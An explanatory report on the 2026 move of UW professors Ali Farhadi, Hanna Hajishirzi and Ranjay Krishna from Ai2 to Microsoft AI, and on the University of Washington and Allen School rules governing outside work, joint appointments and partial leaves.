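# University of Washington professors at Microsoft AI: the joint posts of Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna

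## The March 2026 hires and what was said about the university posts

Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna are computer scientists on the faculty of the University of Washington, a public university in Seattle. In March 2026 all three left the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit research institute where Farhadi was chief executive, to join the Microsoft group that builds the company's own advanced AI models. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, first reported the move on March 23 and said the three would keep their faculty positions.

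A professor with a joint post works for a university and a company at the same time. This raises questions such as how much of the professor's week belongs to the university and who looks after the doctoral students. All three were used to having two employers. But Ai2 gives away its models and the data and code behind them, while Microsoft runs a business on its models and has not released its most advanced ones.

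### The three professors

Farhadi works on computer vision. According to Ai2's biography of him, he has been a professor at the university since 2012 and first joined Ai2 in 2015 to lead its computer vision research. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a startup that ran deep learning models directly on people's devices. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire, and he led machine learning work at Apple until he returned to Ai2 as chief executive in July 2023. If the biography is right about his professorship, he also kept the university title while at Apple.

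Hajishirzi works on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Her university page lists her as the Torode Family Professor, with adjunct appointments in electrical and computer engineering and in linguistics. At Ai2 she was a senior research director and co-led OLMo, the institute's flagship family of language models. She was also a co-principal investigator on a $152 million project, with money from the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, to build open AI models for science. In an earlier profile, GeekWire attributed her work partly to a belief that the public should know more about powerful AI models.

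Krishna is an assistant professor, the most junior of the regular professorial ranks. His research combines computer vision with language, robotics and the study of how people interact with computers. A version of his personal site from before the move lists him as director of PRIOR, Ai2's computer vision team, and co-director of RAIVN, a lab at the university. He also led the development of Molmo, Ai2's family of models that work with images and text.

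Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer, went with them. She had worked with Farhadi at Xnor.ai and at Apple. She has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, but GeekWire reported no faculty post for her.

### Ai2, the Allen School and Microsoft AI

The late Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, was involved with all of the institutions here, and their names are easy to confuse. The three hold their professorships at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering, or Allen School. Ai2 is a separate organization that Allen founded in 2014. It has its own board and had roughly 200 staff when Farhadi left.

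The university and Ai2 are linked mostly through people. Besides Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna, one example is Noah Smith, whom the University of Washington lists as both an Allen School professor and a senior director at Ai2. Smith co-directed OLMo with Hajishirzi. He stayed at Ai2 when the others left and leads the project that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia support.

Ai2 specializes in fully open models. It publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, along with the training data, code and evaluation tools, so that outside researchers can rebuild the model or find out where some behavior came from. GeekWire noted that most leading AI labs do not do this. Some companies publish only the weights.

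Microsoft AI is a division of Microsoft with its own chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who set up the Superintelligence team there in November 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at most intellectual work, though Suleyman prefers the phrase "humanist superintelligence". Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that he presents the effort as a contrast to the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft has named health care, energy and AI companions among the team's areas of work.

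Microsoft and Ai2 had ties well before the March 2026 hires. When Ai2 (2023) announced Farhadi's appointment as chief executive, the press release included a warm endorsement from Peter Lee, who was both an Ai2 board member and the Microsoft corporate vice president in charge of its research arm.

### From March to May 2026

Ai2 told its staff on Thursday, March 12, that Farhadi was stepping down, and he left the next day. He also gave up his seat on the board. Lebrecht's departure became public at the same time. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, took over as interim chief executive. Farhadi did not say where he was going.

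Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the transition for about six months. They would have started around September 2025, some weeks before Microsoft announced the Superintelligence team. So Farhadi was probably considering leaving before this particular job came up, although he and Microsoft may have been talking privately.

The following week, Microsoft reorganized its AI business and took Suleyman off the consumer side of Copilot, its AI assistant, leaving him free to concentrate on the Superintelligence team. That same week, Hajishirzi and Krishna spoke on behalf of Ai2 at Nvidia's annual GTC conference in San Jose. Hajishirzi sat on a panel about the future of open models with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

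GeekWire reported on Monday, March 23, that Hajishirzi and Krishna were going to Microsoft with Farhadi. Farhadi confirmed his move on LinkedIn the next day. Suleyman also posted about the hires on LinkedIn, praising Farhadi for the more than 100 models Ai2 released in one year and Hajishirzi for the number of citations to her work.

In May, GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft. Besides the four already named publicly, it listed Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, and said the ten included the core of the OLMo effort. Microsoft confirmed that they had joined the Superintelligence team, and Ai2 confirmed that they had left.

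### Why they left Ai2

Three explanations have appeared in the press, and they rest on evidence of different quality.

Hilf said on the record that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale of AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Asked why Farhadi could not do that at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic funds.

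The figures support his point. The project that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia support comes to about $30 million a year. Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, is a $3.1 billion foundation that was created on Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025. A company that spends billions a year on computing would spend $3.1 billion in a year or two.

The second explanation concerns that foundation and comes from people whom GeekWire described only as having knowledge of the situation. They said the fund was moving away from giving Ai2 a yearly sum for its overall budget and would instead require it to submit proposals. They expected the fund to prefer real-world applications of AI to building open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own uses. Researchers who build such models would then have to justify each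 project to a funder that preferred other work.

A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader program strategies. In the reply GeekWire quoted, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied a change in how the fund hands out money. Hilf said that all of Ai2's programs for 2026 had full funding, and the anonymous sources agreed, so if funding played a part in the departures, the worry was about 2027 and after.

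The third explanation is demand from Microsoft. The company had relied heavily on OpenAI for its most capable models, and Suleyman told Fortune in November 2025 that Microsoft AI had spent about a year on a "self-sufficiency effort," even as it sought to extend the OpenAI partnership. It had already recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ai2 group had experience training good models cheaply, which those earlier hires did not necessarily have.

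Farhadi's own account is compatible with all three. On LinkedIn he called the job a chance to do something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone" (a frontier lab is a group within a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability). He wrote that Microsoft also had the data, the software and the business customers. GeekWire quoted neither Hajishirzi nor Krishna on their reasons, so the on-the-record evidence is only about Farhadi. They may well have left for much the same reasons, since they also build large models.

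Ai2 played down the loss. In March Clark thanked the departing researchers and said that a "broad, experienced team" would carry on the work with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. In May a spokesperson spoke of "a small number of departures" and pointed to a new computing cluster that had come online the week before. Only ten people out of about 200 left, but they included the core of the institute's best-known project.

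Ai2 has nevertheless continued to release fully open models. On December 3, 2026, *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) introduced a new generation of the Molmo models, whose development Krishna used to lead, again with open weights, data and code. The release is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the departures, that Ai2 was giving up building models altogether. It does not rebut Hilf's point, which was about the very largest models.

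### What they do at Microsoft

Farhadi joined as a corporate vice president. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*, relying on a Business Insider report, placed him under Suleyman, who reports to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

In May GeekWire described the Superintelligence team as led by Suleyman, but in a profile of August 27 it called Farhadi the head of the team. Suleyman probably runs the division and Farhadi the team inside it. Suleyman had not left, as *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) still described him as the chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November. It is unclear when Farhadi took charge. Suleyman had cleared his schedule in March to lead the superintelligence work himself, so either he handed over the daily running of the team between May and August or GeekWire used "led" loosely in May.

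There is less information about Hajishirzi and Krishna, and GeekWire gave no job title for either of them at Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed in May that the people from Ai2 were working on the team's core mission and on post-training. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text or images and train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and behave as they want. This work suits Hajishirzi, who lists post-training on her university page as one of her main research goals.

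By August the team had produced models for coding, cybersecurity and image generation, and was working with the Mayo Clinic on a health care model based on the clinic's data. On November 17, Microsoft AI announced seven more models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), including MAI Code 2, which reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

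These are commercial products, and the emphasis on price fits what Farhadi told GeekWire in August. He expected AI competition to turn next to cost, reliability and specialization. When asked about artificial general intelligence, he answered, "I don't understand what that means." He said he was still "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out an open release from Microsoft, though GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term.

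### What was said about the faculty posts

GeekWire reported little about the university posts. On March 12, before anyone had named Microsoft, it wrote that Farhadi "is expected to remain a professor" at the Allen School. On March 23, it wrote that he, Hajishirzi and Krishna would probably join Suleyman's organization "while retaining their faculty positions." GeekWire named no source for either statement and introduced the March 23 story as something it "has learned."

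None of the statements GeekWire quoted from people it named mentions the university. The passages from Farhadi's LinkedIn post are about Microsoft's advantages, those from Suleyman's are about the new hires' talents, and Clark's statement is about Ai2. GeekWire did not quote anyone from the university or the Allen School in either of the March stories.

The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* later said that all three "will retain their university positions," dropping GeekWire's "expected." The article is a short retelling that credits GeekWire for part of its content and adds no reporting of its own on this point, so it does not independently confirm GeekWire's account.

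In August, five months after Farhadi joined Microsoft, GeekWire wrote in a profile of him that he "is also a professor at the University of Washington." The profile was based on an interview that same week, and it is better evidence than the earlier forecasts because it describes his position after the move. It does not cover Hajishirzi or Krishna. Hajishirzi's university page lists her as a professor, but it also lists her as a senior research director at Ai2, which she no longer is, so it cannot show what her position has been since the move.

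GeekWire did not report what share of their time the three would give to the university, how long the arrangement would last, or whether the university would keep paying them and how much. It also did not mention teaching or supervising doctoral students.

These gaps matter because a professor can "retain" a faculty position while on unpaid leave for a year, or while teaching a full load and advising a company for a few hours a week. Judging by his job title, Farhadi is very unlikely to have the second arrangement, since he is a corporate vice president with a team to run. GeekWire did not give Hajishirzi's and Krishna's Microsoft titles, so even that much is hard to infer about them.

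## How much paid outside work the University of Washington allows

University of Washington professors need permission under Executive Order 57 whether they advise a company for a few hours a week or run a team there. The order, issued by the university's president and published as the *Outside Professional Work Policy*, dates from 1978 and was last amended in 2015.

Under University of Washington rules, university duties come before outside work. Full-time faculty owe the university full-time effort, and part-time faculty owe a corresponding share. The university accepts that it can benefit when professors gain experience and build ties with industry through outside work, but professors have no right to do such work and need advance approval for each request.

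### The state ethics law behind the policy

Professors at a public university are state employees, so Washington's Ethics in Public Service Act applies to them. According to the Washington State Executive Ethics Board's guide *Compensation for Outside Activities* (2025), state employees may not accept anything of economic value under an outside contract or grant unless the arrangement meets certain conditions. For example, the employee must actually do the work, the work must fall outside the employee's official duties, and the employee must not have used the state job to create the outside one.

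A professor could easily break these conditions. For example, a computer scientist who studies language models for the university and builds them for a company would have trouble showing where the official duties end. In 2005 the legislature let universities write their own procedures to replace parts of the act. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.52.220*, the current version of that provision, faculty who follow the university's procedures count as complying with the parts of the act that the procedures replace. The university calls this protection a safe harbor, but it does not generally provide a lawyer if someone later challenges the outside work.

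A professor who doesn't follow the procedures loses the protection. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.52.480* sets the maximum penalty at the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times the value of what the person received or sought, plus any damages to the state and the costs of the investigation. If the state's ethics board counted a $500,000 company salary as what the professor received, the maximum would be $1.5 million, plus those damages and costs.

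At least one actual penalty was far smaller. The Washington State Executive Ethics Board's *Stipulated Facts, Conclusions of Law and Agreed Order* (2021) settled the case of a full-time tenured professor of construction management who had also worked full-time for an engineering company, starting in October 2015. Neither employer knew about the other job. The professor told investigators that the two jobs together took 80 to 100 hours a week.

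The professor agreed to a $2,000 penalty, repaid the university $9,420 in travel money and retired. The agreed facts include a breach of the outside-work policy, but the board's legal conclusion was about misuse of state resources, and the money at issue came from improper travel claims. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the board would penalize an undisclosed second job alone.

### Getting a Form 1460 approved

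Faculty request approval for paid outside work on Form 1460. The University of Washington's current guidance page, *Outside Professional Work for Compensation (Form 1460)*, defines compensation to include salary, royalties, shares, stock options, travel, free software and the rights to inventions. Pay that a professor waives or redirects to a charity also counts. The policy therefore covers professors who work only for stock or give their salary away.

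The work also has to be "professional", meaning it draws on the same expertise as the university job. According to the University of Washington's *Outside Activity Guidance*, an engineering professor with a part-time customer service job at a burger or pizza shop would probably not need approval, but an epidemiologist who consults for the same shop might. The university also exempts some ordinary academic activities, such as guest lectures and review panels at American universities. These exceptions clearly don't cover an AI professor who trains models for Microsoft.

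On the form, the professor names the organization, describes the work and gives its start and end dates and the number of days. The professor also has to state whether students or other university employees will take part, and whether the organization funds the professor's university research. The request then goes through three offices:

1. The department chair reviews it and makes a recommendation.
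2. The dean reviews it. On the University of Washington's *Request for Approval of Outside Professional Work for Compensation (Form 1460)*, both chair and dean certify that the work will not interfere with the professor's main obligations, duplicate university duties or overlap with the professor's grants.
3. The Office of Research checks that the form is complete and issues the decision, sometimes with conditions.

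Under the order, the dean makes the final decision on simple requests. The office of the provost, the university's chief academic officer, decides requests in which the professor would be an employee or manager of the company, own part of it or have a potential conflict of interest. A dean alone therefore cannot decide a request to work at Microsoft. The university's Director of Compliance now reviews requests that involve a closer relationship than ordinary consulting.

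Approval lasts at most one year. The university recommends that requests follow its July-to-June year, and a professor needs a separate form for each organization and each year. A job that began in late March would need one form up to June 30 and another from July 1. The professor must also file again if the relationship changes materially, such as when a consultant joins the company's board, or if the work will take more days than the university approved. If someone files late, the Office of Research keeps the form on record, but the late form does not make up for the missing approval.

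Some professors cannot get approval at all. People on H-1B visas, a common work visa for foreign academics, may not do outside work.

### The one-day rule

Executive Order 57 allows full-time faculty up to 13 calendar days of outside work in each academic quarter "in which the individual is employed", an average of one day a week. With approval, a professor can do more in one quarter and less in another, as long as teaching and grant work do not suffer. Eight hours, including travel, count as one day, so eight weekly one-hour calls add up to one day.

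A professor on a 12-month appointment works all four quarters and can spend up to 4 × 13 = 52 days a year on paid outside work. One on a nine-month appointment works three quarters, which allows 3 × 13 = 39 days. According to the University of Washington's *Faculty time off and leaves*, nine-month faculty are paid for nine months of service and have the summer off. They can also do outside work on every summer weekday, which adds 13 × 5 = 65 days and brings the total to 104. The Allen School advertises its tenure-track jobs as full-time with nine-month service periods, so the limit for most of its professors is probably 104 days.

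A full-time company job takes 260 weekdays a year (52 × 5). A nine-month professor who used every day of outside work the university allows, including every weekday of the summer, would reach 104 days, which is 156 short. Even with 30 days off for holidays and vacation, the company job takes about 230 days, more than twice what the university allows.

The limit changes when a professor's university appointment is reduced. In its current guidance, the University of Washington says only that it prorates the days for part-time faculty. In an earlier version of the same page, it explained that part-time faculty could use all the time the university did not pay for, plus one day a week prorated to their appointment. Someone with a half-time appointment could thus work elsewhere for half of each week plus another half-day. The university bases the calculation on the professor's FTE (full-time equivalent,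 where 100% is a full-time post) during the outside work, so temporary partial leave counts as a reduction.

| University appointment | Outside days allowed per year | Share of 260 weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 12 months | 52 | 20% |
| Full-time, nine months | 39 + 65 = 104 | 40% |
| Half-time, nine months | 117 + 65 = 182 | 70% |
| One-fifth time, nine months | 164 + 65 = 229 | 88% |

By this calculation, a professor could fit in a full-time company job with normal holidays only by cutting the university appointment to about a fifth. The university does not generally approve days of outside work above the limit, and tells faculty to arrange leave or something similar with their school. Professors can take leave from all or part of the job.

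One line in the guidance seems to contradict the figure of 104 days. The university gives examples of what it usually does not allow, and one is more than 52 days of outside work in a year, without leave, by someone at 100% FTE. Read literally, this would stop a nine-month professor from using most of the 65 summer days that the same page explicitly grants.

The order sets no yearly limit, only a limit of 13 days for each quarter of employment, so 52 is the total for someone who works all four quarters. The university probably wrote the 52-day warning before it added the 65 days to the page, and didn't rewrite it afterward. What appears to be a still older version of the page already had the warning but counted only the 39 days for nine-month faculty. That version left summer out of the count and didn't require approval for most work that took place only in summer.

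So the better reading is that 52 days is the limit for 12-month appointments, while nine-month faculty have 39 days during the academic year plus the summer. Approval is discretionary, so a cautious dean could still refuse anything above 52. The disagreement doesn't matter for a full-time company job, because 230 days is far above either number.

### Deeper involvement

The number of days is not the only obstacle. A full-time professor could not normally run a team at Microsoft even on one day a week, because the order has stricter rules for what it calls "deeper involvement" with a business. Five things trigger them:

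- extensive consulting for a for-profit business
- substantial ownership of a company whose work is close to the professor's field
- a line-management position, meaning a post in the company's chain of command
- taking part in the company's day-to-day operations
- a key, continuing role in its scientific or technical work

The university reviews consulting and ownership more closely and may approve them. Management, daily operations and key scientific roles "should not be approved for full-time faculty". A professor can normally do such work and stay at the university only with an appointment reduced "by a fraction consistent with the level of activities".

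This rule covers more than executives. On Form 1460, the university gives being an employee as its example of taking part in day-to-day operations, so an ordinary research job at a company would count even if the professor managed nobody. That makes it less important that Hajishirzi's and Krishna's job titles at Microsoft are not public. The words "should" and "normally" leave some room for exceptions, and the order gives supervisors discretion to interpret the policy.

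A move from Ai2 to Microsoft may also bring in rules that did not apply before, because the order's section on deeper involvement is about commercial enterprises and Ai2 is a nonprofit.

A professor who wants approval for deeper involvement must disclose the time commitment, the pay, any shares and the expected benefits to the company and the university. The supervisor then considers whether the job would damage morale, distort academic programs or steer students' work, and whether the results of university research would stay freely available. The university routinely attaches conditions to its approval and may require a written plan for managing conflicts. By November 15 each year, the professor must send a summary of the past year's activities to the supervisor, with a copy to the provost.

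The rule on management and key scientific roles predates the AI boom. The computer science department circulated it, word for word, in the University of Washington's *UW Faculty Code Regarding "Involvement with Commercial Enterprise, Deeper than Consulting"* (1999). Oversight was tighter then. Supervisors had to consult the state attorney general's office before approving such work, and approval depended on a review every six months. Today the consultation is optional, and the order requires the yearly summary instead of the six-month reviews.

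Professors also need approval for outside work during unpaid leave and unpaid summer months because, according to the order, the public still sees them as representing the university. On the University of Washington's *Unpaid Leave of Absence Request Form* (2025), faculty indicate whether the leave is for outside work and whether they have an approved Form 1460. In another engineering department, according to UW HCDE's *Faculty Leave* (2024), the professor gives the leave request and Form 1460 to the chair, and Form 1460 then goes to the college and the Office of Research.

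### Disclosing financial interests

Faculty use Form 1460 mainly to request permission for outside work. Those who do research or help commercialize it must separately disclose financial interests that could bias them. For example, a professor who compares language models in a university study might favor the company that pays most of the professor's income.

The University of Washington's policy on financial conflicts of interest, *GIM 10*, requires faculty to disclose outside pay above $5,000 in a 12-month period, including pay they expect but have not yet received. Anyone on a full-time company salary is therefore over the threshold from the first day. The same threshold applies to shares in a publicly traded company such as Microsoft, but any stake in a private company must be disclosed. The interests of close family members in the same household also count. Faculty have 30 days to disclose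 a new interest and must renew their disclosures at least once a year.

Disclosing an interest and getting Form 1460 approved are separate requirements. If the university finds that an interest could directly and significantly affect the research, it can impose a management plan, require changes to the project or stop it. Following such a plan can give the professor further protection under the ethics act, according to *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role*, a guide from CoMotion, the university's technology transfer office. The university publishes details of a managed conflict only where a research funder or a regulation requires it.

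## The Allen School's rules for long and partial leaves

Most University of Washington professors can take only two years of unpaid leave at a time for outside work. The Allen School has its own exception, which lets a professor take half-time leave for six years or a smaller leave with no fixed end date. The full text is in an appendix to the school's *10-Year Self-Study*, which it wrote in 2022 for an outside review.

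### The university's two-year limit

The University of Washington's *FCG Chapter 51 Faculty Leave and Vacations*, part of its Faculty Code, allows a professor to take full or partial unpaid leave for up to two consecutive years if the dean agrees. A professor on partial leave gives up a stated share of the job's pay and duties. After two years, the professor must work at the full appointment level for at least one academic year before going on leave again, unless the provost grants an exception.

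This section of the Code took effect on June 12, 2026, and no faculty member objected to it, according to the UW Faculty Senate's *Legislation* page. The limit itself is older, since UW's Department of Human Centered Design & Engineering cited it in leave guidelines from February 2024.

Under the University of Washington's *Leave without pay* policy, faculty on nine-month appointments can take up to six consecutive academic quarters of leave, and those on 12-month appointments can take up to eight. Any leave during a quarter counts as a full quarter, whatever its length or percentage. A leave from March 1 to April 1 therefore uses two quarters, winter and spring, and a professor on 10% leave reaches the limit as quickly as one on 100% leave. Summer doesn't count for nine-month faculty, so one who started a leave in September 2026 would have to return in September 2028.

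The university also tells faculty not to use leave to turn their regular job into a different one, for example by taking every spring quarter off. Spending half of each week at a company for five years would conflict with both the time limit and this warning.

### Why the school wanted an exception

The school argued that two years is too short for the relationships computer scientists now have with industry. Modern AI research needs more computing power than a university can usually provide. Companies have that computing power, as well as teams of engineers and useful data, such as large web crawls. A professor who works at a company continuously can use all of these.

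Some company jobs also take longer than two years to do properly. A professor setting up a research lab in Seattle for a company may need several years to establish it and hand it over to a successor. When a company buys a professor's startup, it may require the professor to stay for some years.

The school also wrote that rigid leave rules were causing some of the best professors to leave academia, and that students suffer when they go. Ed Lazowska, a longtime Allen School professor, made the same argument in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024), an article from UIDP, a membership organization for universities and companies that work together. "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero," he said.

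That is true if the professor would otherwise quit, but if the professor would have stayed full-time, the school has lost half of that professor's time. The school did not estimate how many people fall into each group. In its self-study, it reported that it had lost several professors to other universities over the previous decade and that its salaries appeared to have fallen behind those of its peers. Longer leaves do not obviously help against a better offer from another university, unless the professor's main reason for staying is access to Seattle's companies.

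The last reason was financial. The school accepted that there is a good case for the two-year limit, because a professor on long leave holds a position that could go to someone who would teach and do research full-time. Most departments would want that position back. But the state legislature had been paying for the Allen School to grow faster than it could hire, so the school already had unspent salary money and no immediate need to recover more from professors on leave.

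This was a reason to make an exception then, but it may have weakened since. The school had about $25 million in reserves in 2022 but expected them to shrink quickly as hiring caught up. GeekWire reported in 2026 that the school had added 40 faculty members since 2019.

The financial argument also leaves out teaching. The growth that produced the spare money left the school short of professors, and degrees awarded per tenure-track professor rose from 6.7 in 2015–16 to 10.0 in 2021–22. An unpaid leave saves a salary, but someone still has to teach the professor's courses. The school recognized this problem and reserved the right to limit how many people go on leave at once.

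### How long each kind of leave can last

The university's general rules cover the first two years of any leave for outside work. From the third year on, the school calls the leave an "extended leave", and its maximum length depends on how much of the university job the professor gives up. The lengths in the table include the first two years.

| Arrangement | Maximum length | Eligible ranks | Main duties |
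|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33% leave | No fixed limit | Assistant, associate and full professors | Two courses a year, in different quarters; two-thirds of working time on campus; regular work with graduate students; research and committee work in proportion |
| 34–50% leave | Six years | Associate and full professors | One and a half courses a year, with the option to buy out the half; research, committee work and faculty meetings in proportion |
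| Permanent cut to as little as half-time | No limit | Associate and full professors | No separate list |
| 51–100% leave | Four years | Associate and full professors | Co-advising graduate students and meeting them regularly in person; an active academic research program; help with hiring in the professor's field |
| Distinguished Affiliate, after resigning the faculty post | No stated limit | Former holders of a tenured or tenure-track post | Continued engagement with the school, without guaranteed university pay |

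The school seems to have based its rules on a full load of three courses a year. Two courses are two-thirds of that load, which matches a 33% leave, and one and a half courses are half of it.

The school compares a leave of up to 33% to an ordinary teaching release, in which a professor covers part of their university salary from other funds and teaches one course fewer. During the leave, the professor spends that time working for a company. The outside work must fit closely with the professor's research and directly speed it up, which the school does not require for larger leaves. Professors on these smaller leaves must also keep teaching undergraduates and may not be away from campus for long stretches.

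In the main part of its self-study, the Allen School wrote that faculty can be on 33% leave "permanently". But according to the full text in the appendix, the school approves even these leaves one year at a time, and only while the professor can show that the arrangement still benefits the university and the school can manage the absence.

A professor on 50% leave still has substantial university duties. The teaching requirement is one and a half courses a year, which the professor can meet by alternating between one and two courses or by buying out the half-course and teaching one. The professor also sits on committees such as graduate admissions and faculty recruiting. The school's Executive Committee can approve different duties if they amount to the same work. Expectations are similar at UW HCDE, where a tenure-track professor on 50% leave for the academic year teaches one full course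 and one student research group.

The list for leaves of 51% or more does not include classroom teaching. The list may be incomplete, since the school asks every applicant for leave, whatever its size, to submit a teaching plan, and it considers undergraduate teaching in its yearly reviews. Still, a professor on 80% leave could probably arrange to teach no regular courses, leaving mostly research, work with graduate students and hiring.

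Even those duties are hard to reconcile with the current Faculty Code for someone on 100% leave. Under the June 2026 version, professors "accrue no obligations" to the university while on leave, and those on partial leave accrue none for the share of time they are away. Yet the Allen School expects professors on 100% leave to co-advise students and run a research program. The school could treat these activities as conditions for approving the leave. A leave of 80% or 90% avoids the problem because the professor still has a small university job that can include them.

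Staying slightly below 100% leave can also preserve benefits. According to the UW School of Public Health's *Reduced Responsibility, Leave Without Pay, Roster FTE Options for Professorial Track Faculty* (2025), a guide for another part of the university, faculty must keep at least 5% active FTE to remain eligible.

Unlike the university, the Allen School does not allow professors on extended leave to do any consulting on top of the leave. Someone on 50% leave can therefore spend about 98 weekdays of the academic year at a company, rather than the 117 allowed under the university's general guidance.

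### Who can apply

Professors normally need three years of full-time employment at the university before they can work for a company more than one day a week. In exceptional circumstances, the school can approve a leave of up to 33% before then. People with joint appointments may be eligible if at least half of the appointment is in the Allen School, but the other department and its dean must also agree.

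Only associate and full professors can take an extended leave of 34% or more. A leave counts as extended only after two years, and the university's general rules apply until then. An assistant professor with three years of service could therefore ask for a leave of 50% or 100% for up to two years. To stay on leave longer, the professor would have to reduce the leave to 33% or be promoted to associate professor, which normally comes with tenure.

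Leave also affects the timetable for that promotion. Assistant professors must come up for tenure by a fixed deadline, usually in their sixth year. According to the *UW Faculty Policy Primer*, an academic year does not count toward the deadline if the professor's FTE was below 50% for at least six months. A 51% leave for a whole academic year would give an assistant professor an extra year, but a 50% leave would not. The university generally does not allow discretionary unpaid leave in the year of the final tenure review, and the Allen School rules out extended 1–33% leaves in that year.

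### How the school approves a leave

The director of the Allen School, the dean of engineering, and the provost (or the provost's designee) must all approve an extended leave, one year at a time. A professor with a six-year plan therefore has no commitment from the university beyond the current year, and any of the three can refuse to renew the leave.

The school's timetable for the following academic year runs through the spring:

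1. By March 15, the professor tells the director about the planned leave, or does so as soon as the need becomes known.
2. By April 15, the professor submits the paperwork.
3. By June 15, the school aims to have the approval in place.

A leave request is automatically refused if the professor submits the paperwork late or ignores an email about the leave from the director's assistant. A professor whose request is refused has to do the full university job.

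The paperwork includes the leave form, Form 1460 and a questionnaire. In the questionnaire, the professor states how much time they will spend on campus, how they will manage conflicts of interest, which courses and committee work they will keep, and how they will look after each student and postdoctoral researcher. The professor also has to explain how the leave would affect colleagues, for example if nobody else in the field could take over a course.

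The professor must make a convincing case that the university is the "top priority in the long term". This is plausible for someone on 33% leave, who still spends most of the week on the university job. It is harder to believe of someone who has spent three years on 80% leave, and the school gives no test for deciding when the university has stopped coming first. The limits of four and six years partly make up for this, because the professor eventually has to choose.

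Even if a request meets all the criteria, the director, with advice from the Executive Committee, can refuse it if the leave would harm the school or put too many people on leave at once. Hajishirzi was an elected member of that committee in 2022.

The policy does not limit how many people can be on leave. In their *Report from Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering Review*, the school's outside reviewers, Kurose, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), called joint appointments with industry a competitive advantage, but warned that it was "neither possible nor advisable" to run a department with all or most of its faculty on partial leave. The school was well short of that in January 2024, when UIDP counted 19 of its 75 tenure-track faculty in joint employment.

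### The annual review

Each year, the school reviews the work of anyone on a leave of 34% or more. It considers the professor's research, graduate students' progress, undergraduate teaching, contributions to the curriculum, involvement in school life and mentoring of junior colleagues. The school should renew the leave only if it judges the professor "meritorious", the university's term for satisfactory performance in the yearly review that also determines raises. It reviews professors on leaves of 33% or less on the same schedule as full-time faculty.

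Magdalena Balazinska, then the school's director, acknowledged "the risks inherent in partial leaves" in her reply to the outside reviewers, *Allen School Response to 2022 Program Review Report* (2022). She wrote that the school had a separate written policy and a rubric for the annual decision. The policy and rubric cover teaching, advising, funding for graduate students, committee work and physical presence. The school did not include the rubric in its self-study, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a shortfall would end a leave.

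In 2022 the school considered the arrangement a "net win", but admitted that it was still struggling to keep professors on partial leave involved in its wider work. A rubric can only partly solve this problem, because a director can count courses and committee meetings but cannot easily measure whether a professor is around to help a new colleague or notice that a student is in trouble.

### What professors give up

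Besides losing salary, professors on a leave of 34% or more have lower priority for teaching advanced graduate courses, which are often the ones closest to their research. They also have lower priority for named professorships and chairs, and for other opportunities in the school.

When a professor has spent at least a year on leave at this level, the school treats the time as equivalent to a sabbatical (paid leave for research or professional development) when it ranks later sabbatical requests. Professors who take a sabbatical must return full-time for at least one academic year before another leave, or repay what the university paid them while they were away. The dean can instead let them return at 67% of full-time or more for two years.

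Professors on large leaves also lose their vote in faculty decisions. The UW School of Public Health sets the threshold at more than 50% leave, while the University of Washington states in its primer that faculty may not vote in any quarter when they are on leave, and does not distinguish full from partial leave. Under either rule, a professor on 80% leave can interview a job candidate and argue for the hire, as the Allen School expects, but cannot vote on it.

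### The leave clock

The school adds up a professor's years of leave even when the percentage of leave changes or the professor comes back for a while. After an extended leave, the count returns to zero only after the professor has worked at 100% for three consecutive academic years.

The school gives the example of a professor who takes an 80% leave for two years and then a 50% leave for three, comes back for one year, and goes on leave again. The first year of the new leave counts as the sixth year of leave, because the year back at the university neither adds to the count nor resets it.

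| Academic year | Status | Years of leave used |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% leave | 2 |
| 3–5 | 50% leave | 5 |
| 6 | Full-time at the university | 5 |
| 7 | Leave again | 6 |

The school does not give a percentage for the last year in its example. It would presumably be 50% or less, because leaves above 50% are limited to four years. After that year, the professor would have used up the six-year allowance. If the professor had instead stayed full-time through years 6, 7 and 8, a leave in year 9 would have started a new count.

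The example also suggests that a professor who has used all four years of a large leave could, instead of resigning, move to a 50% leave for years five and six and then to 33% or less. UIDP confirmed the last step in 2024, when it described a reduction to 33% as one of the choices at the end of a 50% leave. The school does not explicitly describe a move from a large leave to 50% after exactly four years, but its rules do not exclude it.

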